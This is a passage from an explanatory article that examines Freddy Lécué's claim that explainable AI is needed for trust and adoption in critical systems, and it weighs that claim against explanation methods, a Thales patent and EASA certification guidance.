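# Freddy Lécué on explainability as a route to trustworthy AI in critical systems

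## What does Lécué claim about explanation and trust?

As chief AI scientist at a Montreal laboratory of Thales, the French aerospace and defence group, Freddy Lécué (often printed as Lecue) argued that industries running critical systems will not adopt machine learning at scale unless it can explain its decisions. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that looks for ways to give people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. It took shape soon after deep learning revived AI in the mid-2010s. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) wrote in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* that the spread of automation and rising performance made the question of understanding such systems unavoidable.

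Lécué finished his doctorate in 2008 and has spent most of his career in corporate research. According to the Knowledge Graph Conference's *Freddy Lecue*, a speaker page, he led research on large-scale reasoning systems at IBM Research from 2011 to 2016, then worked at Accenture Labs in Ireland from 2016 to 2018. In January 2019 he joined CortAIx, the Thales laboratory. Alongside these jobs he has been a research associate at Inria, the French national institute for computing research. He left Thales in August 2022 to become an AI research director at J.P. Morgan in New York. That date comes from his biography in *On Explainable AI* (2023), the page for a tutorial he helped teach at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The latest dated evidence of where he works is J.P. Morgan AI Research's *Research Papers*, which listed him as an author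 in January 2025. He made his argument about critical systems during his three and a half years at Thales, which builds them.

### Critical systems, opaque models and kinds of explanation

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, destroy property or cause a mission to fail. In *IA de confiance* (2021), Juliette Mattioli, an AI expert at Thales, distinguished between safety-critical systems, whose failure may injure or kill someone, and mission-critical systems, whose failure may ruin the task they support. Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* includes pilot assistance in fighter aircraft and dialysis equipment in hospitals among its examples.

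Some models need no separate explanation. In slides for the AAAI tutorial *Explainable AI in Industry*, Lécué, Gade and colleagues (2020) give a toy decision tree that sorts people into fit and unfit. The tree first splits people by whether they are under 30 and then, depending on their age, by whether they eat a lot of pizza or whether they exercise in the morning. Anyone can follow these steps, which makes the tree interpretable. A deep neural network is opaque by comparison because its output depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can read a reason from them.

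Engineers use post-hoc explanation for opaque models, applying a separate method to explain a model after it has been trained. A feature attribution scores how much each input (a pixel, a word, a loan applicant's income) contributed to a prediction. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model.

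In safety engineering, assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and certification is an authority's formal finding that the system meets the rules for that use. A manufacturer can do its assurance work well and still have no certificate, because the authority decides whether to grant one. In European civil aviation, that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which, according to Thales, does not currently envisage authorising AI for the most critical functions.

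### The argument

Lécué set out his case in *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, which the journal *Semantic Web* printed in 2020. Most of the paper is a survey. He goes through ten areas of AI, from machine learning to robotics, and for each one describes what needs explaining, what existing methods achieve, and where knowledge graphs might help (a knowledge graph is a database of things and the named relations between them, over which a program can reason). The case for explanation as a source of trust takes up one paragraph of the introduction and returns almost word for word in the conclusion. It is the motivation for the survey, and he does not test it there. Filled out from his conference talks and the joint tutorials, it runs as follows:

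1. Learned models, neural networks above all, give no rationale for their decisions.
2. People who operate critical systems will not act on an output that comes without a rationale.
3. An explanation helps engineers to debug a system, and helps an operator to decide in real time whether to follow a recommendation.
4. Explanation therefore "will increase acceptance and user trust".
5. So the adoption of AI at scale, particularly in industries with critical systems, depends on explanation.

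Lécué says that a learned model gives no rationale. He cites several attribution methods but thinks they fall short. Feature importance, he writes, is about correlation, and local explanation is about numerical similarity, and an explanation should go beyond both. Heat maps over an image capture no meaning and leave the viewer to interpret them. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, on the Knowledge Graph Conference page, he gives an example from defence in which a system recognises an object as a mine by comparing it with similar observations. The system has no common-sense knowledge about mines, so it cannot give a reason that a person could use. Many of the post-hoc methods in common use would not meet his standard for an explanation.

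The premise about operators has the least support. Lécué never states it as flatly as the list above does. He writes that industry faces a "dilemma" over applying AI in products at scale, and that major industries "remain puzzled" about its impact. In the organisers' summary of his 2021 talk, *On The Role Of Knowledge Graphs In Explainable Machine Learning*, he raises the problem of how people can trust a critical system that makes decisions without a rationale. He cites no survey of operators and no project that a customer abandoned for lack of an explanation. As a chief scientist at Thales, he was well placed to hear what such customers wanted, so his testimony has some value. But he was also the contact for the Thales XAI Platform, the company's explanation software, and the 2020 slides end with his address for anyone who wanted to try it.

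Explanations can also be useful without increasing trust. Engineers use them for debugging, which usually reveals faults. Lécué and colleagues describe a network that predicted diseases from chest X-rays. Feature attribution revealed that it was responding to marks radiologists had made on the images rather than to the pathology. Anyone who saw that explanation should have trusted the network less. Engineers can repair such a fault, and the repaired network may deserve more trust, but that trust comes from the repair, and the user need never see the explanation. A driver or pilot deciding in real time does need to see one, and it should expose a bad recommendation as readily as it supports a good one. The claim that explanations "will increase acceptance" covers only the good recommendations.

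The sentence about acceptance and trust is a prediction about human behaviour, and it has no citation in the manuscript. According to the journal's record of the paper, the three reviewers commented on references, typos and wording in August and September 2019, but none of them addressed the claim about trust.

### Trustable AI has four parts

In Lécué's diagram, a system needs more than explainability to be trustworthy. He presents "trustable AI" as a combination of valid AI, responsible AI, privacy-preserving AI and explainable AI, and divides explainable AI into human-interpretable and machine-interpretable kinds. He gives robustness as an example of validity but does not define responsibility or privacy.

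Explanation is one of four parts in this scheme, so a system that explains itself clearly is still not trustable if it has poor robustness or leaks personal data. The joint slides include a similar warning that explanations "cannot answer all users' concerns", since people may have follow-up questions. The diagram has no rule for trading one part against another. For example, Lécué does not address whether a manufacturer with an opaque network could make up for the missing explanation with exceptionally thorough testing, which may be the most important question for critical systems.

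His prose emphasizes explanation more than the diagram does. In the paper's abstract, he calls XAI the "core backup" for industry to apply AI in products at scale. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, he lists "robustness, trust and in particular explanation" as requirements for mass adoption. Explanation is "the one asset to have" for large-scale deployment in critical systems, according to a slide in the 2020 tutorial. The deck has eight authors, but Lécué very probably wrote those words, because the slide introduces the Thales platform and he was the only author from Thales.

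These phrases are consistent with the diagram if Lécué thought explanation was the part most lacking. He does write that researchers had studied explainability less deeply for machine learning than for other branches of AI. That is a claim about what was most lacking in 2019, and it is much weaker than a claim that explanation is enough.

### Adoption, justified trust and certification

Three claims about explanation and trust are easy to confuse. The claim about adoption is that companies will not deploy AI at scale unless it provides explanations. The claim about justified trust is that explanations give people good grounds for relying on a system. The claim about certification is that an authority needs explanations before it can approve a system. Any of these could be true without the others. A company might adopt an opaque system because it makes money, a user might trust a wrong answer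 because the explanation is plausible, and an authority might approve a system on test results alone.

Lécué clearly links the adoption of AI to explainability, but the strength of the claim varies. The 2019 talk abstract describes explanation as "strongly required for mass adoption". The paper makes a weaker claim, that adoption is "intrinsically connected" to explainability together with responsibility, validity, privacy and trust. The claim is weaker still on the pages for the joint AAAI tutorials, *On Explainable AI* (2021 and 2022). There, Lécué and his fellow presenters describe explanation as important and "even crucial in some applications", and ask which applications really need it in order to deploy AI at scale, allowing that some may not. Their industrial examples are similarly mixed, and include obstacle detection for autonomous trains and aircraft performance as well as flight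 delays, contract risk and employees' expense claims.

Lécué predicts that trust will rise, but that doesn't establish that it should. When trust is justified, people rely on the system appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Justified trust also requires faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, because an unfaithful explanation can reassure people about a process that never took place. Lécué sets neither standard in the paper. He comes closest in the 2021 talk. According to the organisers' summary, he concedes there that the rationale behind a decision is sometimes incorrect and proposes using background knowledge to validate outcomes. In a joint slide from 2020, a satisfied user of explainable AI thinks "I know why you succeed or fail", followed by "I understand, so I trust you". But a user who knew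 why the system succeeds or fails would sometimes withhold trust.

Neither the paper nor the abstracts of the two talks mention certification. In the 2020 slides, the title of the train case includes the phrase "Certification (Trust)", but the text beneath describes a person validating the train's recommendation and mentions no certifying authority. The slides' part on regulation deals mainly with data protection, discrimination and American fair-lending law, under which a bank must be able to explain a credit decision. Those laws protect people affected by decisions, and do not require an authority to find that a train is safe. These texts therefore do not justify attributing to Lécué the view that certification depends on explanation.

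Nor is there much sign that he has changed his mind since leaving Thales. The 2023 tutorial, which he helped to give six months after joining the bank, repeats the rationale of the previous two years: people who work with machines need good communication, trust, clarity and understanding. His research has moved to newer models, including the reward models that developers use in training language models. One title may hint at second thoughts about the tools. The 2020 slides put logistic regression first among interpretable models, and in 2024 Lécué was a co-author of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*

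### The Thales formula

Thales and people there other than Lécué pair "certifiable" with "explainable". The introductory text to Thales' podcast *How do we make Augmented Intelligence a reality in critical systems?*, with Siegfried Usal and Jean-François Gagnon, calls for technologies that are "certifiable, explainable, and trustworthy". Mattioli makes the clearest claim about certification in Thales' article, where she says that a system's behaviour has to make sense to its user, to the designer who debugs it and to "the auditor who certifies it".

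Thales also has a list of four. In an interview, Thales' *The artificial intelligence on which the critical systems that we develop...*, David Sadek, a company vice-president responsible for AI research, gave the four as validity, security, explainability and responsibility. Lécué's list differs only in having privacy instead of security. In a white paper, Thales (2026) replaced security with robustness but kept the other three, including explainability.

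Lécué and Sadek differ more over where trust comes from, which for Lécué is understanding. Sadek says that calling a system trustworthy is not enough and that "you have to prove it", and he adds that some systems need certification before use. His first priority is validity, though he admits that machine learning still has no sure method for it. He cites a standard that sets a maximum probability of hazardous failure per flight hour. The interview gives this maximum as 10<sup>-6</sup>, while another version, Thales' *Trusted AI*, gives 10<sup>-9</sup>. In both, Thales is aiming for 10<sup>-12</sup>. Whichever maximum is correct, the standard limits how often a system can fail, and an explanation of one decision cannot show that the system meets it.

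Sadek wants explanations for a different purpose. He imagines a digital co-pilot that tells a pilot to turn 45 degrees in 30 miles. The pilot, who had planned something else, asks why. The pilot can use an answer about a storm or a military threat ahead, but not one about the activation of layer 3 of a neural network. If the pilot has five seconds to decide, the answer has to arrive within that time. Both Sadek and Lécué want reasons in terms of storms and mines, but a neural network doesn't store what it has learned in that form.

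## How did he propose to produce the explanations?

At Thales, Lécué's main attempt was a software platform that could explain a model in several ways. *Thales XAI Platform* (Lécué, Abeloos and colleagues, 2019), a two-page paper for that year's International Semantic Web Conference, introduced it. Lécué and colleagues describe the thinking behind it in the 2020 tutorial slides. An explanation can point to similar cases, to the inputs that drove a decision or to a what-if scenario, and it can take the form of text, a graph or a picture. Different operators need different kinds, so the platform combined four techniques: Grad-CAM heat maps, Shapley values, counterfactuals and knowledge graphs.

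### Heat maps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) makes a heat map of the parts of an image that pushed a network towards a label. It works on convolutional networks, the standard kind for images for most of the 2010s. Such a network has layers of filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever it has found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from one of the last layers and calculates how much the score for a label, such as "boat", would rise if the numbers in each grid rose slightly. The average for a grid becomes its weight. The method then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the original image:

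w<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂y/∂A<sub>k</sub>(i,j)

heat map = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>)

Here y is the score for the label, A<sub>k</sub> is the grid from filter k, and Z is the number of cells in the grid.

The grids in the last layers are coarse, so the bright area is blurry. It also shows where the network responded without identifying what it responded to. If the area around a boat lights up, the network may have responded to the hull or to the water beside it. The slide on the platform puts Grad-CAM under the heading "model-agnostic", meaning that a method works with any kind of model. That is true of Shapley values and counterfactuals, which only require running the model on different inputs, but Grad-CAM needs the internal values of a particular kind of network.

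### Shapley values

For a neural network that predicted the performance of aircraft engines, Lécué used Shapley values. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To explain a model, engineers treat the inputs as the members and the model's output as the earnings. The Shapley value of input i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

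N is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the change in the output when i joins the group. The first is a weight, and it makes the whole sum an average over every order in which the inputs could arrive. (The 2020 slides print this weight upside down.)

For example, a hypothetical model predicts an engine's temperature from two inputs, A and B. It gives 600 degrees with neither input, 620 with A alone, 610 with B alone and 650 with both.

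| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to 50, the whole rise from 600 to 650. Shapley values always have this property. They also give zero to an input that never changes the output, and equal scores to inputs with equal effects. No other scoring method meets these three conditions and also produces scores that combine linearly when two models are added together.

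The scores still don't show that the inputs interact. A alone adds 20 degrees and B alone adds 10, so the remaining 20 degrees appear only when both are present. The Shapley values split those 20 degrees equally, giving scores of 30 and 20. An engineer looking for the cause of an overheating engine would want to know about the interaction. Lécué and colleagues acknowledge that attributions ignore interactions or average them out. They also say attributions are useless for a model that answers "true" whenever an image has an even number of black pixels.

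Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. An engine always has some air pressure, so the software must replace the real value with others, which different methods choose differently. The slides illustrate the problem with a man who has indigestion. His doctor blames an ulcer and his wife blames the turnips he ate. Both are right, because the doctor is comparing him with healthy people and his wife is comparing today with other days. The number of outputs required also grows rapidly, from four for two inputs to more than a million for twenty. Sampling reduces the amount of computation, but according to the slides the calculation remains infeasible for models with hundreds of inputs, such as those that process images.

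### Counterfactuals

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the invented engine model predicts more than 640 degrees. With both inputs, the prediction is 650, so the alarm sounds. One correct counterfactual explanation is that without A, the prediction would have been 610 and the alarm would have stayed silent. Another is that without B, it would have been 620, with the same result. A has the higher Shapley value, but a mechanic could silence the alarm by removing either input.

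Software that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change that alters the outcome, so someone must first decide how to measure the size of a change. The search can also suggest changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older when applying for a bank loan, even though the platform's slide recommends counterfactuals because people can act on them.

### From scores to reasons

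Lécué's complaint about correlation and numerical similarity understates what the scores show about the engine model. They are exact facts about the model, since removing A does change its output. But the model learned from correlations in its training data, and the scores don't explain why a real engine should behave as predicted.

An operator might ask why the model produced an output, or why the output is likely to be true. Attribution helps with the first question, which matters most to an engineer debugging the model. Lécué mostly objects that it answers the second poorly. Someone who must decide whether an object in the water is a mine needs evidence about the object, and a list of influential pixels is poor evidence.

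In the manuscript he submitted to *Semantic Web*, Lécué hoped that knowledge graphs would provide the explanations. He argued that existing methods treat data as a flat list of features and leave out the context that a graph records. He suggested using a graph to judge which cases are similar in meaning, and to shorten a large decision tree by replacing groups of its nodes with single concepts. For neural networks, he wanted new architectures that would "natively encode explanation", perhaps with layers that represent logic. He also listed unsolved problems, including whether apparently meaningful units inside a network are real or "a chimera".

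In the first round of the journal's published reviews, in June and July 2019, the reviewers disagreed about Lécué's manuscript. Dagmar Gromann recommended acceptance. An anonymous reviewer recommended rejection because the role of knowledge graphs was "not convincingly established or explained", and complained that Lécué had not made clear what kind of graph he meant. Guilin Qi asked for a major revision, finding the discussion of opportunities very brief in places and noting that in the part on computer vision Lécué asked questions without giving any clue how a graph would help. After Lécué revised the paper, Qi wrote that the changes had addressed these comments, an anonymous reviewer praised the improved account of the opportunities, and the journal accepted it. The paper was a survey with no experiment for the reviewers to assess, and Lécué's other work shows more clearly what a graph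 can do.

### Concepts instead of numbers

Lécué had worked on an explanation method of this kind before he joined Thales. Lécué and Wu (2018), in *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, started from three findings in social science. Explanations are a form of social interaction, so they need terms that people understand. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. And they choose the explanation that seems most relevant to them, which may not be the most direct cause. The method has four steps:

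1. It selects training examples that resemble the case in question, along with some extreme examples, from both the predicted class and the other class.
2. It uses a knowledge graph to turn their numbers into concepts.
3. It looks for broader concepts that cover several examples, then removes those that the other class shares.
4. It ranks the concepts that remain, and shows them beside concepts from the other class as a contrast.

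Lécué and Wu illustrate these steps with records of 306 people who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The classifier uses a patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes under the arm in which doctors found cancer to predict whether the patient will survive for at least five years. It predicted survival for a 30-year-old patient who had the operation in 1964 and had one affected node. The highest-ranked explanation was that the patient belonged to the "Silent Generation" (born between 1925 and 1941), while the contrasting group mostly belonged to the older "G.I. Generation".

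This explanation is easy to read, but it just restates the patient's age. It is based on younger patients in the data tending to survive, which is the kind of correlation Lécué later criticised. It also leaves out the number of affected nodes, the only input that measures how far the cancer had spread.

The explanation also does not closely follow the classifier's calculation. In the example, *k*-nearest neighbours classifies a patient by a vote among the most similar patients. Lécué and Wu draw their extreme examples from the convex hull, the outer edge of the whole data set, which they treat as the classifier's decision boundary, although the real boundary runs between the two classes. Patients on the outer edge may have had no vote, so part of the explanation can come from people who had no effect on the prediction. The paper has only this one worked example, with no user study or comparison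 with other methods.

### Adding context to a detected object

At Thales, Lécué applied knowledge graphs to object recognition. Thales Canada's *Enhanced image object detection using semantic knowledge graph augmentation*, a patent with Lécué, David Beach and Tanguy Pommellet as its inventors, contains a detailed design. They filed the full application in February 2021 and the United States granted the patent in September 2024. Their examples of its use include detecting obstacles in front of trains, submarines and aircraft. The system works as follows:

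1. An engineer specifies the labels to expect, such as "signal" or "person". The program finds them in a knowledge graph and extracts the links between them, for example that a paddle is an accessory of a boat.
2. A neural network draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score.
3. The program sets aside any detection whose score falls below a threshold, such as 40%.
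4. For each remaining detection, it checks which linked objects the network has also found in the image, and adds up their confidence scores.
5. If the total passes a second threshold, the program raises the confidence of the original detection. Otherwise it leaves the score alone or reduces it.

In the version they describe most fully, the network recognises 600 categories of object, and the graph is DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia that covers 95% of them. Their one illustrated scene shows people in a boat. The network first detects a man (46%), a person (66%) and a paddle (50%). After the program uses the links, the score for the man rises to 56% and the score for the paddle to 74%, and three new objects are detected: a second paddle (74%), a boat (58%) and a life jacket (52%).

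The inventors define a confidence score as the percentage of such identifications that have been correct in the past. Someone would have to check that objects identified as paddles with a score of 74% are paddles 74% of the time before the new scores could have that meaning. The patent includes no such check or benchmark results, yet the inventors write that the higher scores let other systems "place an increased reliance on the object detections".

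Context can also make mistakes look more credible. If the network mistakes a plank for a paddle and a log for a boat, the link between paddles and boats strengthens both detections. As a safeguard, the inventors prevent detections that fail the second threshold from raising the scores of others, but two mistakes that support each other can both pass. Correct detections of unusual objects, meanwhile, may get no support from context. A sofa on a railway line has little connection with signals and signs, so its score would stay the same or fall, although the driver badly needs to know about it.

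A test of a similar method gives some reason for doubt. Fang and colleagues reported in 2017 that a knowledge graph helped detectors find more objects without losing precision. Lemmens, Jancura and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Object Detection Meets Knowledge Graphs*, rebuilt the method from scratch and could not confirm this. On COCO, a standard collection of images, the graph raised recall (the share of real objects found) from 47.2% to 47.9%, but lowered mean average precision, which also penalises false detections, from 27.9 to 27.2. On the smaller PASCAL VOC collection, both measures fell by 0.3 points. With a more practical confidence threshold, recall did not change and precision still fell. Fang's formula differs from the one in the patent, and later experiments with Fang's method have found modest gains. Lécué's design might do better, but the replication shows that its performance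 needs to be measured.

### The mine and the graph

In the 2021 talk with the mine example, Lécué presented a system that combines machine learning with a graph of 4,233,000 resources to give what he calls a "human-like explanation". A resource can be any entry in a graph, such as a particular person or city, so the figure indicates how much background knowledge the system had, not how many kinds of object it could recognise.

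Suppose that a network labels an object in the sea as a mine. The program links the label to the graph's entry for naval mines, which lists a mine as a weapon that contains explosives and often hangs from a mooring cable. The first two facts are true of every naval mine, so only the cable can help to decide whether this object is one. The program uses the graph to choose what to look for, then checks the image for evidence. If the network also finds a cable there, the label gains support. If it finds a flag and a fishing net attached to the object, an operator has a reason to reconsider.

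### An explanation of the network, or of its answer?

In the boat scene, the graph explains only part of the final score. The paddle's score rose from 50% to 74% because the program found linked objects in the image and added 24 points. The graph accounts faithfully for those 24 points in a way a person can follow, but it does not explain the first 50, which came from the neural network. The network might have responded to the shape of the paddle or to the glare on the water. The inventors concede that the network's own reasoning "generally cannot be explained to a person", and they offer the links as grounds for accepting its answer.

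Such grounds can be useful even when they reveal nothing about the model. In a project at Accenture, Lécué looked for abnormal expense claims, such as unusually high hotel prices, and combined the company's records with public knowledge graphs and a database of events. A suspicious hotel bill may make sense once an auditor learns that a festival filled the city that week. The auditor can check the festival's date without knowing how the model works. The danger is that someone may mistake the festival for the model's reason and trust the model more on later claims.

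In the 2020 slides, Lécué and colleagues use graphs in the projects on object detection, flight delays, contract risk, expenses and cancer relapse, but not in the two closest to the critical systems that Thales builds, an aircraft engine and a train that must identify obstacles. For the engine, they list Shapley values alone. For the train, they list epistemic uncertainty, a measure of how unsure a model is because it has seen too little relevant data.

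A knowledge graph can also help researchers study the network itself. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations* proposes a test for features that researchers think they have found inside a network. The test builds a decision tree to predict which inputs have the feature, using only properties from a knowledge graph. If the predictions are accurate, those properties offer a plausible definition of the feature, and if not, researchers have reason to doubt the meaning they gave it. Neither the boat scene nor the cancer example includes such a check on what the model had learned.

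## What can an explanation contribute to certification?

Lécué comes closest to discussing certification in an example about a self-driving train, which Lécué and colleagues call "Obstacle Identification Certification (Trust)" in their 2020 tutorial slides. When there is an obstacle, the train recommends either going on or returning to the station. A person must then validate the recommendation using an explanation that the train displays.

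The train identifies obstacles using semantic segmentation, in which a neural network labels every pixel of an image, for example as "rail", "person" or "vegetation". The detector in the boat scene only drew boxes around objects. Labelled pixels show an object's outline, so software can work out whether a branch lies across the rails or beside them.

For the explanation, Lécué and colleagues list epistemic uncertainty, but they do not give their method of estimating it. A common one is to train several networks on the same task, each from a different random start, and measure how far they disagree. The training data push the networks towards the same answer for familiar sights but leave them free to differ over unfamiliar ones. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pixel belongs to a person, the calculation is

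epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> H(p<sub>m</sub>)

Here p<sub>m</sub> is the probability network m outputs, M is the number of networks and p̄ is their average probability. H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even chance.

Suppose one network gives a 99% chance that the pixel belongs to a person and another gives 1%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1, while each network alone has an entropy of only 0.08. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.92. If both networks give 50%, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Both outputs then indicate that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because of fog, and training on more images might not help.

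An uncertainty score of 0.92 means the operator should not rely on the label. The score doesn't explain the label, but it is more useful to an assessor than most explanations because engineers can check it. They can run the system on thousands of new images and count how often the label is wrong when the uncertainty is low. The reliability of this check depends on the images. If none of the training data showed a fallen tree at night, the networks might all give it the same wrong label, harmless vegetation beside the track, and a test set with the same gap would not reveal the mistake.

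Lécué and colleagues report no such count, name no railway safety standard, and do not use the uncertainty score to argue that the train is safe.

### What an authority asks for

Certification of conventional software starts from written requirements. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can write code for it, then test the code against the requirements in reverse order. In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), Terrier, a programme director at the French research institute CEA List, explains why machine learning does not fit this process. Engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it. This is generally impossible for the weights of a neural network, because nobody can break "detect a person on the track" into instructions for individual weights.

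Authorities therefore need other evidence, and civil aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on what it should be. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, summarised its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA does not regulate trains, but most of its questions apply to the train as well:

| Evidence | Question about the train | What an explanation could add |
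|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | In what light, weather and speeds may the system run? | A sign that the network depends on a condition the engineers left out |
| Data quality | Do the training images cover those conditions, with correct labels? | A sign that the network learned from an irrelevant mark or background |
| Performance | How often does the system miss a person? | Nothing, because this takes test results |
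| Robustness | Does glare or a dirty lens change the label? | Ideas for which disturbances to test |
| Traceability | Which data and which version of the network went into this train? | Nothing, because this takes good records |
| Monitoring | How will staff notice if performance falls in service? | Help in finding the cause of an incident |

Engineers have to define the operating domain first because the rest of the evidence depends on it. A miss rate measured on clear summer days does not predict the miss rate in a snowstorm, so they need to state where the system may run before they can judge whether they have enough data. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) treats this definition as central to EASA's approach.

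The word "explanations" appears once in EASA's list of questions for applicants, under the human role, beside alerts, override and training. EASA also warns there that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The train's operator, for example, might approve every recommendation out of habit. An authority would want to know whether the operator's role is realistic, which the explanation on the screen can only partly show.

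### Explanations for assessors and for pilots

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. The festival that accounted for a high hotel bill in Lécué's expenses project would not count as an explanation under this definition, because it is not information about how the software reached its result.

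EASA separates two kinds of explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. They want to see the model's inner workings in detail so they can find its limits, detect bias and identify the kinds of input it handles badly. Operational explainability is for those who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They need explanations suited to their task that help them understand what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

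EASA lists "support certification and oversight" among the purposes of the first kind, and building the user's trust among the purposes of the second. Lécué's argument about acceptance mostly concerns the second. An assessor who wants to know where the network fails would learn little from an explanation about storms and mines, even if it makes sense to a pilot. One explanation will rarely serve both purposes, which supports Lécué's decision to put several techniques on the Thales platform.

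EASA calls explainability a key property that "any safety-related AI-based system should possess". But the agency also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and a separate part of its framework covers how to reduce the risk that remains. Under this guidance, a manufacturer seeking approval can compensate to some extent for a missing explanation. Lécué's diagram of trustable AI left open whether this was possible.

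The guidance sets stricter limits based on how much harm a failure could do. Aircraft engineers give each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level from A, for the most critical, to E. In the 2024 paper, EASA would initially accept no machine learning at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. EASA says this is because applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of its hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, it cites the lack of mature methods for calculating generalisation bounds. A better explanation for the pilot would not supply these bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data it learned from.

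These are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements will depend on both a system's authority and its effect on safety.

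The case for operational explanations may weaken as machines are given more authority. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be far away or absent. If nobody is there to validate a recommendation, nobody needs an explanation in time to act on it, though engineers and accident investigators would still need explanations. On Lécué's train, a person remains in charge of critical decisions, and much of his argument depends on that person being there.

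### One check in a long process

Thales makes the strongest claim that certification depends on explanation. In its 2026 white paper, *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, Mattioli and five colleagues call explainability one of four prerequisites for moving towards the approval "and even certification" of a critical system. Lécué is not an author. The paper also describes the engineering process step by step, so readers can see how much that process relies on explanation.

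Engineers traditionally draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA says that it and its partner adapted this into a W for machine learning in 2020, in a first joint project on neural networks. Thales's version has two parts.

The first V takes place on the computers where engineers train the model:

1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the model, and define the operating conditions it must handle.
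2. They collect and prepare data that cover those conditions.
3. They choose a type of model, train it and refine it.
4. They verify the result through simulation, tests on rare and extreme cases, tests of whole scenarios, an analysis of the model's explainability, and an analysis of how well the tests cover the operating conditions.

In the second V, engineers put the finished model on the hardware that will go into the vehicle. They repeat the earlier tests and add new ones for speed, memory and power consumption, since a model that worked on a large computer may respond too slowly on a small one.

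Explainability therefore appears at the fourth step, as one of five verification activities. Thales wants engineers to write measurable criteria for the properties that drive this work, and gives stability, generalisation, robustness and reproducibility as examples. Explainability is not among them, and the white paper gives no criterion for passing the explainability analysis, which is a large gap for a property that is supposed to be a prerequisite. An assessor could check whether a model misses fewer than one person in a million, but it is much less clear what result would make its explanations good enough.

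Some of the evidence has to come after deployment. Thales recommends runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors for conditions outside the approved domain and can switch to a backup or restrict what the system is allowed to do. This offers some protection even if nobody understands why the network failed. Thales also notes that an enemy may camouflage its tanks overnight, and that engineers cannot repeat the whole W every time they update a model in response. They would have the same trouble with explanations, because an analysis of the network may not hold after an update.

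Lécué's preferred remedy, the knowledge graph, also makes certification harder. According to Thales, authorities have already certified simple rule-based systems under existing standards, but advanced reasoning engines and many-layered ontologies (formal descriptions of concepts and their relations) are too complex for traditional methods. Terrier likewise finds that the elements of symbolic AI have clear meanings but that their number makes the whole system hard to verify. If a graph can change a confidence score that an operator relies on, as in Lécué's patent, an assessor has to consider errors in the graph as well as in the network.

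SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in 2025, tried to build explanation into safety engineering for such systems, with case studies in rail, road vehicles and space. *SAFEXPLAIN* (Abella et al., 2023) set out the project's plan to combine methods for explaining whether a prediction can be trusted with safety designs that vary with how critical the function is. This aim is closer to the train's uncertainty score than to the reasons Lécué hoped to get from knowledge graphs. Working demonstrators can show that engineers can combine these parts, but an authority would still need evidence about a particular product in its own operating domain.

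### Proof without explanation

Terrier gives explanation a smaller role in certification than Thales does. He distinguishes a system's acceptability to its users from its certification. Explainability to the user, like transparency and fairness, mainly concerns acceptability. For certification, he writes, the engineering view predominates. Its concerns include reliability, robustness, security and interpretability, which here means understanding a model's internal behaviour well enough to predict it. But engineers can sometimes establish how a network will behave without finding a reason that a person could follow.

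Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The method checks whether the estimate always moves in the right direction when an input changes, and calculates upper and lower bounds on how much of the input space breaks this rule.

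A very small invented network shows how such a method can find a fault. It estimates the braking distance d, in hundreds of metres, from the landing speed s on a scale from 1 to 2:

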